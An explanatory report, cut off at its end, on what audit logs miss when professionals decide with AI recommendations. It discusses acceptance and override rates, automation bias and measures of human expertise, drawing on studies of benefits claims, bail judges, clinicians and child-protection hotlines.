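# Unrecorded judgement in AI-assisted decisions: what audit logs miss and how to capture reasoning at decision time

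## What does an audit log record when a person decides with an AI system's help?

An audit log automatically records who saw or did what in a computer system, and when. Hospitals, employers and public offices keep such logs, and many now use AI systems that recommend a diagnosis, a score or a course of action to a professional, who makes the final decision. The log of such a decision usually holds the system's output, the action the professional took and a timestamp. It seldom records how the professional got from the output to the action. That information belongs in a decision record, which sets out how a person reached a decision, including what they considered and why they followed or departed from the AI output.

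Audit logs owe much of their form to computer security. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, its version of a US government security control, requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people or objects involved. It does not list the reason for the event. A person whose claim for support has failed needs that reason, whereas an investigator tracing a break-in can do without it because she mainly needs to know which account opened which file.

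In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each claim with its supporting documents and recommends granting or refusing it. A caseworker reviews the recommendation and presses Accept or Reject. In a typical month, the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which caseworkers accept 940 and reject 60. Managers can get these totals from the log, but they cannot tell from it how many of the 940 claims a caseworker examined.

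### One decision, step by step

A woman whose employer has cut her hours applies to the office and attaches three payslips. At 10:02 the system outputs "refuse, income above the limit". This step can be recorded well because the software can store the output with the model version and the documents it processed.

When a caseworker opens a claim, the log may record the time the page opened. It is less certain whether the AI system's recommendation was on the visible part of the page, and some systems don't guarantee that it is displayed at all. For example, *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health-data standards body HL7, covers suggestions that outside services send to a hospital's patient-record software. Each suggestion arrives on a "card", which the hospital's software may display or leave out.

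Next, the caseworker may or may not read the recommendation, and the log doesn't show which. If she does, she weighs it against other information. She might notice that the oldest payslip dates from before the cut in hours, remember a similar claim from last year and ask a colleague. The log may record that she opened the payslips, if she did so in the same system, but it doesn't record what she compared, remembered or discussed.

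At 10:15 she presses Accept, and the software writes the entry. The trace therefore records the start and end of the decision well, but gives little evidence of whether her review in between added anything. James Alan Miller, an editor at the trade publisher TechTarget, also places AI's influence in this middle stage. He says a recruiter or manager still takes the last step, but often starts from a summary, score or shortened list that the software has prepared.

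### A typical log entry

The entry for this claim might look as follows.

| Field | Value | What the field leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 4471 | Which documents the caseworker relied on |
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether she knew of this version's weaknesses |
| AI output | Refuse: income above limit | Whether she read it |
| User | Caseworker 17 | Whether she consulted anyone |
| Action | Accept | Whether she agreed, and with how much of it |
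| Time | 12 March, 10:15:40 | What she did in the minute before |
| Reason | (blank) | Why she accepted |

When a clinician accepts a suggestion under the HL7 specification, the record software can send back a message with four items: the card's identifier, the outcome "accepted", the suggestion's identifier and the time. One click can be enough to trigger it. The message has no field for the clinician's identity, which is typically in the earlier request for advice, so an auditor has to join the two messages to find out who accepted what.

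When the clinician overrides a card, the message can also include a reason code, picked from a fixed list (such as "Patient refused"), and a free-text comment. Both are optional. The format has no equivalent field for a reason to accept. It also has no outcome for a suggestion that the clinician accepted and then changed, though the message does identify which suggestions she chose when a card holds several. A draft of the next version, HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, keeps the same two outcomes and treats any other value as an error.

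If a clinician ignores the card, the software sends no message, partly because she might still act on it later. A missing message could therefore mean that the card never reached the screen, that nobody read it, or that a clinician read it closely and decided against it without clicking. It could even mean that she accepted the suggestion, because the software sends no message if the card or the suggestion lacks an identifier.

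Official lists of fields follow the same pattern. *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), a US government explainer for developers of certified health software, lists the minimum fields for feedback on certain decision-support tools: the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user, the date and the location. For the European Union's AI Act, *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) checks logs for a system identifier, timestamp, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs built around system events are insufficient for high-risk work because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight between people and systems. It proposes extra fields, including oversight checkpoints and the owner of the final decision.

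### Accepting, reinterpreting and rejecting

A person who accepts an AI output acts on it as its designers intended. A person who rejects it sets it aside or acts against it, and the log then contains an override, which is a recorded action that departs from the output. Reinterpretation falls between the two. The person follows only part of the output, or uses it in a sense or for a purpose its designers did not intend.

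*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a similar choice for air traffic controllers, who can accept a recommendation, override it with their own judgement, or modify it, for instance by adjusting the parameters of a proposed solution. A modification changes the action, so a log can record it, and air traffic control systems already log every action along with voice communications. Reinterpretation is broader and may not change anything a log could record. For example, a caseworker who has learned that the system often misreads weekly pay might treat "income above limit" as a warning that it may have made this mistake, and check the pay period. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports similarly untidy behaviour among clinicians in Danish hospitals, who pause, change the order of their steps, double-check outputs and delay acceptance.

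When the screen has only two buttons, the log records many different kinds of decision as Accept. Suppose that four caseworkers each accept a recommendation to refuse claim 4471. The first works out the income from the payslips and reaches the same answer. The second doubts the oldest payslip but defers, assuming that the system has allowed for it. The third agrees that the claim fails this month but thinks the stated ground is misleading, so she uses only part of the output and writes to invite the claimant to reapply once a payslip reflects her new hours. The last has eleven claims to clear before lunch and clicks without reading. Apart from the user and the time, the four log entries are identical. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, however, the office would need to clarify the income rule for the first caseworker, explain the system's limits to the second, and cut the workload of the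 last.

Deference and the unread click are close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring work with older, non-AI automation: users overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. The report also finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, where its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that the bias affects both novices and experts and that training alone does not prevent it. A caseworker's twenty years of experience are therefore poor evidence that she checked claim 4471.

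An accepted output is also poor evidence of automation bias, since the person may have accepted it because it was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, discusses a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's incorrect output. This requires a record of the person's judgement from before they saw the output. Neither the entry for claim 4471 nor the HL7 message has a field for it.

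Even a log that held the correct answer to every case would miss some of the AI system's influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants without AI recommendations wanted strong evidence before they answered yes. Recommendations shifted participants towards accepting weaker evidence, while their overall performance stayed constant. A caseworker who shifted in this way could make as many correct decisions as before, but her mistakes would fall on different claimants. Neither her accuracy nor her rate of agreement with the system would necessarily reveal the shift.

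### What the record is for

How much these gaps matter depends on why the office keeps a record. It may want to check the system, hold a person to account or learn from practice, and each purpose requires different information.

To check the system, the office needs the outputs, the model version, the final decisions and, ideally, an independent finding of what the right decision was. Hospitals offer an early form of this practice. In *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, which covers radiology and pathology, Lundström and Lindvall (2022) describe "overruling logs", which record each time an expert adjusts or discards an AI result. A software update on a scanner can degrade an AI system's performance without anyone noticing it in a single case, but a change in the pattern of overruling across many cases can reveal the problem. They add that the same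 statistics could show differences between diagnosticians or a need for training.

Medicare, the US public health insurer, is running a pilot called WISeR that uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure after human clinical review was 84%. Reviewers had reversed more than half of what the software did not approve (22 of 38 percentage points). The essay urges hospitals to keep similar records of the alerts they override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. Such counts are enough to raise concern about a system, even when nobody records reasons, but they are weaker evidence that its decisions are sound. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* notes that recorded human acceptance does not by itself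 establish that the accepted result is correct. The same caution applies to the 940 accepted recommendations in the benefits office.

Holding a person to account requires a fuller record of each case. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), public agencies compile the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choice, so that a court can later review whether the decision was rational and lawful. The woman who made claim 4471 needs that material for her own claim, and a monthly total is no use to her. Miller, writing for TechTarget, similarly distinguishes an audit trail from a "decision trail". He says an audit trail can establish what happened, when, who did it and who approved it. A decision trail must also preserve the available evidence, what the AI summarised or recommended, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer accepted,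 rejected, edited or escalated, which rule applied, and who owned the decision.

To learn from practice, colleagues would need a different kind of detail. They would want to know which claims made a caseworker hesitate (including those she accepted), what decided each one for her, and how each turned out. A sample of cases would be enough, and they would not need her name. Such detail is scarce even in medicine, where *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) concludes that many audit models poorly capture how algorithms, clinical workflows and organisational culture interact. A note that would help a new caseworker, such as "The system misreads weekly pay, so I ignore the income line", can also be awkward to read out at an appeal tribunal.

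### Reasons at the time and reasons afterwards

If the log doesn't include a reason, an organisation can ask for one later. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that institutions such as hospitals need a record of the reasoning as it occurred, not a summary that someone writes afterwards.

Thokozile Phiri, who opened the June 2026 discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* on a European Commission forum, imagined a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Phiri asked whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed, which model version was running, what other information was available and whether the clinician could still have intervened. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts, namely what the clinician saw and whether intervention was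 possible, exist only at the moment of decision, and that no later documentation can restore them. That goes a little too far for the screen itself, which engineers could rebuild if they had kept the right versions and data, but it holds for what the clinician looked at and how they interpreted it.

Mototsugu Shiraki added in the same thread that people who don't state their aim at the time can easily rewrite their rationale later to match the outcome. These are individual practitioners' opinions, without measurements of how often this happens. A reason recorded promptly may still be inaccurate, because people may not know why they decided or may enter whatever is quickest, but it at least predates the outcome and any complaint about it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) observes that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered a record and still fail to establish the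 fact in dispute.

Suppose the claimant appeals, and in September a manager asks caseworker 17 why she accepted the refusal in March. She has handled well over a thousand claims since. She opens the file, sees the payslips and the reason the system gave, and writes that she checked the claimant's income and found it above the limit. She may be sincere, but a caseworker who had accepted the refusal without reading the file in March could open it in September and write the same sentence.

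## What can acceptance and override rates show, and what can they not?

Managers seldom read a log entry by entry. They see deployment statistics that summarise it, such as the benefits office's acceptance rate of 94%. That rate could mean that the system is good or that caseworkers have stopped checking it.

### Measuring reliance on an output

The acceptance rate, which researchers often call the agreement rate, requires only two facts about each case, the system's output and the action that followed:

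acceptance rate = cases in which the action matches the output ÷ all cases with an output

If every case ends in either an acceptance or an override, the override rate is 1 minus the acceptance rate. An ordinary log is enough to compute both, but neither measures how much the AI system influenced decisions. Suppose the system recommends refusing claim 4471. A caseworker who would have refused it anyway raises the acceptance rate as much as one who would have granted it but followed the recommendation.

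The switch fraction separates these two people. It covers only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the system's:

switch fraction = cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's

When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Suppose a caseworker estimates a claimant's monthly income at €1,000, the system estimates it at €1,400, and she settles on €1,300. She has moved €300 of the €400 between her estimate and the system's, so the weight of advice is 300/400, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the system's. The weight is undefined when the two estimates are the same, because the denominator is then zero.

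An ordinary log would contain the output of €1,400 and her final figure of €1,300, but not her first estimate of €1,000. If her first estimate had been €1,200, the log entry would be the same but the weight would be 0.5, and if it had been €1,300, the weight would be 0. The switch fraction cannot be calculated from such a log either, because both its numerator and its denominator depend on first answers. An office can obtain first answers by asking for them before it shows the output, though this takes time and may affect the decision.

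The same number of acceptances can occur with very different switch fractions, meaning the share of initial disagreements in which caseworkers give way to the system. In one version of the benefits office, caseworkers privately agree with the system in 940 cases, disagree in 60 and never give way, so the switch fraction is 0. In another version, they initially disagree in 600 cases and give way in 540 of them, so the switch fraction is 90%. Together with the 400 cases in which they agreed from the start, this also gives 940 acceptances.

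### Two offices with the same log

The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the decisions were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 60 of them are wrong. In one office, careful caseworkers catch 45 of these errors and wrongly reject 15 sound recommendations. In a second office, inattentive caseworkers reject 60 recommendations at random. Each rejection has a 6% chance of catching an error, so they catch about 4. Both offices have an acceptance rate of 94%.

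| | Careful office | Inattentive office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 940 | 940 |
| System errors caught | 45 | about 4 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 15 | about 56 |
| System errors accepted | 15 | about 56 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 30 | about 112 |

If the office had followed the system every time, it would have made 60 wrong decisions. Careful review halves that number and random rejection nearly doubles it, but the acceptance rate is 94% in both logs.

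When each case has only two possible answers, the total follows from a short formula. If E is the number of system errors, R the number of rejections and C the number of errors caught, then:

wrong decisions = E + R − 2C

The log gives R. Even if the office also knew that E was 60, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 120, depending on C.

The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors people caught, since they cannot catch more errors than they reject outputs. If the system made 60 errors and caseworkers rejected only 10 recommendations, at least 50 errors went through. A very low override rate is therefore a warning sign when an independent check has shown that the system errs more often than that. A higher rate does not show that people are catching the errors, as the example of the inattentive office demonstrates.

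A senior colleague could tell the two offices apart by rechecking 20 rejected recommendations from each. She would expect to find about 15 system errors in the careful office's sample and one in the other. This only works if she can establish the right answer, and some organisations have no agreed way to do that. McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, a study at Headway, a US mental health company. Ten auditors checked therapists' intake notes against 13 quality criteria, first unaided and later with a language model's pass-or-fail recommendations on screen. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The large changes were concentrated where auditors agreed with the model at least 90% of the time.

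One of the criteria with more passes was coverage of the patient's trauma history. Therapists may mention trauma in several parts of a note, so the model could have pointed auditors to passages they used to miss. The auditors could equally have deferred to the model. McLeod and colleagues had no independently established answers for these notes, so they could not say which had happened.

An experiment can avoid this problem by fixing the right answers in advance. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 online participants played hiring managers, deciding on each candidate before and after seeing an AI recommendation. In the second half, they also saw a rating of the candidate's personality fit, which they knew the AI did not have. In that half, 77.3% of final decisions agreed with the AI among participants who saw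 its recommendation without its reasoning, compared with 81.7% among those who also saw its reasoning at length.

When agreement was higher, participants made less use of what only they knew. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2% in the group that didn't see the reasoning and by 15.0% in the group that saw the long version. Part of that difference may reflect higher initial accuracy, because seeing the reasoning had modestly raised accuracy in the first half, when participants knew nothing that the AI didn't. The acceptance rate can therefore rise both when decisions improve and when people neglect what they know.

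### What final answers hid in a study of ear disease

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, collected clinicians' unaided answers, which ordinary logs lack. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees classified 100 eardrum images without help. Three months later they classified the same images in a new order, with an AI system's diagnosis on screen, producing 1,300 pairs of answers. The AI's main diagnosis was right for 95 of the 100 images.

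The doctors' first answer differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and they changed to the AI's answer in 395 of these (79%). Most of the changes were improvements, with 379 ending in the correct diagnosis. Junior residents gained the most, with their accuracy rising from 54.4% to 86.6%.

A log of only the final answers would have left out nearly all of this. The published counts imply that about 89% of final answers matched the AI's, so an auditor would have seen roughly 1,150 acceptances and 150 overrides. She could not have known that about a third of those acceptances followed a different first answer, or that the professors switched in 66% of their disagreements with the AI and the senior residents in 84%.

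The harm would not have shown up in these rates either. In 46 assessments, doctors changed a correct first answer to a wrong one. In 13 of these, the first answer had differed from the AI's. Those 13 are only 1% of all assessments, but the AI was wrong so rarely that doctors had few chances to be right when it was wrong. Working back from the published counts gives between 41 and 46 such chances, so doctors gave up a correct answer in roughly three out of ten. This comes close to the stricter measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed, although in some of the 13 the doctor may have switched to a third diagnosis instead of the AI's.

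In the other 33 assessments, the doctor's first answer was correct and matched the AI's, but the doctor changed it anyway. AI advice is an unlikely cause, and Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between two readings by the same person. Such variation probably also produced some of the 395 switches. Others could be due to learning over the three months, since every doctor did the unaided reading first. The 79% therefore measures how often doctors switched to the AI's answer, including some switches they would probably have made without it.

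A comparison group that never sees the output can help isolate its effect without the need for first answers. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This average across many cases can't show for which defendants the recommendation changed the judge's mind.

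### Rates from public services

The best-known acceptance rate from a public service comes from VioGén, a Spanish police system that estimates a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. Police use the risk level to decide on protection. They had made more than three million assessments by 2018, according to González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018), *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book published by Spain's Interior Ministry. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which summarises an outside audit, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

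The 95% figure predates the audit. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Spain has since replaced the system. Its Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) describes a second version with new risk indicators and better calibration, accompanied by a new police protocol. The figure therefore doesn't show what officers do today.

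The acceptance rate was hard to interpret even when it was current. A press report on the audit, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says that officers could only raise the risk level. An officer who thought a score was too high had to keep it, and the log would have recorded an acceptance. The rate also mixes cases with very different stakes. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the system rated about 85% of the women in its active cases as facing little risk of further harm. The most dangerous error is a low score for a woman in serious danger. If officers raise 5% of scores, they may be catching most of these errors or hardly any.

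In Poland, staff could influence the result before the system produced it. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the tool added up points for the answers to 24 questions. Eight of these drew on registration data, and counsellors chose the remaining answers from fixed options during an interview. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile and more than 59 in the third, which in practice excluded people from most programmes.

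One question asked whether the person expected to find work. "No chance" scored 7 points, and "a chance, with support" scored none. Someone with 62 points could therefore move from the third profile to the second if the counsellor interpreted a hesitant reply as "a chance, with support". The log would record that the counsellor accepted the system's profile, although her own judgement had determined it.

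An article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, notes that the rules also made it hard to change a person's category. Yet in the government's evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how far frontline staff oversaw it. A low override rate in such a setting may reflect the rules more than what staff think of the outputs.

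In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city on the US East Coast, where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Recommendations to detain made up about 16% of cases. If they rose to 30%, and judges overrode each type of recommendation at the same rate as before, the overall override rate would rise to about 25%. A manager who saw only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the judges had lost confidence in the algorithm.

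Some published override rates do not describe human decisions. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. The researchers applied a scoring formula to old hospital records and counted a diagnosis as overridden when its score fell below a threshold. No clinician accepted or rejected the diagnoses, and the rate fell because the researchers adjusted the formula.

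### Why the outcome is often missing

To know whether its overrides were right, an office has to compare them with what happened afterwards. Often it can observe the outcome of only one of the two options. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether he returns for trial and whether police arrest him again, but if she detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done.

The benefits office has a similar problem. A later check may reveal that it should not have paid a claim, but many people whose claims it refused will not appeal. Those who do are a poor sample of the rest, since people with a strong case or a good adviser are more likely to appeal.

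Leaving out the cases without an outcome biases the comparison. Judges detain the defendants who worry them most, so the people they release at a given risk score may be safer than those they detain at the same score. An analyst who looked only at released defendants would then overrate the algorithm, because she would miss the riskier people it would have released. Angelova and colleagues calculated how much the missing outcomes could matter by assuming first that no detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

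### Testing whether people add information

When outcomes are known, statistics can recover some of what the log leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether people's decisions contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. The test finds pairs of cases that look the same on record but that people treated differently, and checks whether the difference predicted the outcome.

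Let X be the recorded facts of a case, Ŷ the person's decision and Y the outcome. The test starts from the hypothesis that, for cases with the same X, Ŷ reveals nothing more about Y. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Match the cases into pairs with identical or nearly identical recorded facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human decisions, and count the errors in the resulting dataset.
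3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions have fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

If shuffling almost never does better, people were probably using something that the record lacks.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home, and the researchers compared these decisions with a standard risk score based on nine facts about each patient. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have admitted nearly as many of the patients who needed care.

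The test nevertheless found expertise. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only 2. When doctors admitted only one of two seemingly identical patients, and only one came to harm or needed treatment, they had nearly always admitted that patient. They may have learned something from the patient that the score ignores, such as the use of blood thinners.

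This test doesn't need a first answer, so the benefits office could run it on final decisions. The office would pair claims with the same recorded facts and the same recommendation, one accepted and one rejected, and check which claimants were in fact eligible. It would need outcomes for both kinds of decision. The hospital largely had them, because its records included patients who returned within 30 days of being sent home. The test also assumes that people treat nearly identical cases almost alike unless they know something more, and that their decision doesn't alter the outcome, though Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it often does. Close matches also become hard to find when the record holds many facts about each case, as a file of scanned documents would.

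In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object to audits of this kind because information can be real and still make no difference to a decision. Suppose that the system puts the probability that a claimant is ineligible at 90%, and that a caseworker's local knowledge correctly lowers it to 70%. If the office considers wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equally bad, it should refuse whenever the probability exceeds 50%, so it should still refuse this claim even though the caseworker has improved the forecast.

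Now suppose that the office considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment. It should then refuse only above five-sixths, or about 83%, and her knowledge turns a refusal into a grant. Shah and colleagues measure this effect as "boundary regret", the expected loss from sticking with the system's action after hearing from the person:

boundary regret = expected value of the best action − expected value of the system's action

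Both values use the updated probability. In the example, refusing at 70% has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and granting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the boundary regret is 0.8, measured in wrongful payments. If both kinds of error were equally bad, it would be zero, because refusing would still be the best action. Averaged over everything the person might report, boundary regret equals the value of consulting her.

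Shah and colleagues compared five radiologists with an AI classifier on 500 chest X-rays, looking for five conditions. The radiologists' readings clearly improved the AI's forecasts. But when false alarms counted as five times worse than missed findings, the readings had no estimated value for the decision in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. These estimates rely on a statistical model of how each reading should shift the probability, and they treat the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. Regardless of these data, information can improve a forecast without changing the best decision. A high acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret, because a well-informed person who checks every case may rightly accept almost every output.

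### Judging the quality of overrides

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues asks whether overrides make decisions better, and it has to deal with the missing outcomes of detained defendants. A judge may override simply because she is more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's threshold. To separate leniency from skill, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants, it asks what would have happened had the court released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is:

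difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate.

The researchers had to estimate the second rate because some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail. The court assigns judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so judges on the same shift see similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the people below a certain risk score see 14% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, an estimate for the whole group, including the people who were detained. The researchers repeated this step for many risk scores to find a suitable comparison for each judge.

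On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Yet the better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so ranking them by override rate would have revealed almost nothing about their skill. The evidence suggests the difference lay in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

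These results depend on near-random assignment, which the benefits office would lack if it sent its hardest claims to its most experienced caseworkers. They also assume that the line continues in the same way up to 100%, and that judges pursue only the aim the law allows them, preventing misconduct. A judge who cared mainly about violent crime could look unskilled merely because her priorities were different. Angelova and colleagues tried other ways of extending the line and other definitions of misconduct, including violent crime alone, and got similar results. But even with nearly 38,000 cases, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to establish which judges belonged to the better 10%.

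## What do professionals do with AI outputs that never reaches a log?

The court records in the bail study could not show how judges used information the algorithm lacked. Researchers can learn more about such reasoning by watching professionals at work or asking them to think aloud as they decide. Most of these studies are small, but they describe what people do between seeing an output and entering a decision.

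### Following part of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients shown on a screen. The cases came from real hospital records, and all four patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the clinician chose whether to change the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They had no AI for one case, and for the other three they saw a recommendation from a model trained on the records of about 18,000 patients. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients. The right treatment in such cases is uncertain, so the study measured how the recommendations influenced decisions rather than whether the decisions were accurate.

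Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. An auditor who saw only these figures might conclude that the AI had little effect, because they don't show how differently the clinicians responded to it. Judging by what they said as they worked, seven never changed a decision because of the AI. Two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and three either adopted a recommendation whole or dismissed it, mainly depending on how unsure they were. The other twelve took some parts of a recommendation and rejected, adjusted or postponed others, which the researchers call negotiating.

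One negotiator did not object to the vasopressor that the AI recommended, but wanted to give fluids first and start the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Another already agreed with the AI that a patient needed fluid, and was willing to let the AI decide how much. A log that compared the recommendation with the orders entered at that moment would record the first decision as an override. If the negotiator then ordered the vasopressor two hours later, the log would not connect that order to the recommendation.

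Clinicians also used the AI as a second opinion on decisions they had already made. One of the seven who never followed it said that its agreement "made me feel better about that decision". Another thought harder about vasopressors after a contrary recommendation, but gave fluids anyway. The log would record the first case as an acceptance and the second as an override, although both clinicians had used the output in the same way.

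Some overrides may have happened because of the AI. The researchers used the choice that most senior doctors made without AI as a reference for usual practice. Clinicians matched it in 63% of unaided decisions but only 50% of aided ones. Of the 36 aided decisions that departed from that choice, six fully matched the AI's recommendation and the other 30 did not fully match either. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison favours the unaided decisions because the researchers derived the reference from some of them. If the effect is real, many decisions that the AI changed would appear in a log as cases where clinicians disregarded it.

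### When an output changes the question

In a follow-up study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) tracked individual thoughts instead of sorting people into types. They first joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals to learn how the teams reasoned without the new AI displays. They then asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud through four complex sepsis cases, three with AI and one without. Some AI screens recommended a treatment, while others gave only a risk estimate, the patient's unusual features, or the treatments other clinicians had chosen for similar patients. The researchers noted each hypothesis, doubt and plan, and identified eleven ways the AI's information influenced them.

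Merely mentioning a treatment may have prompted some fellows to consider it. One patient, a man in his seventies, had probably received too much fluid, and every AI screen for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. With groups this small, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

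In another case, the screen flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, although her most recent heart scan had found none. The flag prompted four of the five fellows who saw it to look for other evidence about her heart. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested. A log would show a warning followed by a large fluid order, which an auditor could easily read as carelessness.

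A much larger study suggests that this kind of influence can affect outcomes. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a 17-month trial, covering 4,681 children, that randomized whether the team could see a family's risk score. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

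Children whose teams could see the tool's score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but a log of scores and decisions would have suggested that the teams ignored the tool. With or without the score, they investigated about 30% of reports and did not investigate high-scoring children noticeably more often than low-scoring ones. The difference in injury admissions falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the reduction in a broader index of harm, which combines six kinds of hospital visit, just passes it. Later harm was also somewhat lower among the children whom teams had decided not to investigate, which suggests that the teams had become better at telling who was safe.

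Teams had sensible reasons not to follow the score directly. State law required them to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, and 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. Teams' discussion notes suggest how they used the score instead. When the score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the share with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose by 4.3 points. Grimon and Mills infer that the score summarised the family's past and left workers freer to ask what had changed. These shifts are small, and the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, would have prompted the same discussion.

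### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar score in August 2016 for the staff who answer its child-abuse hotline. When the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more out of 20, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong values, such as zeros in place of real entries, so staff had seen some scores that were too high and others that were too low.

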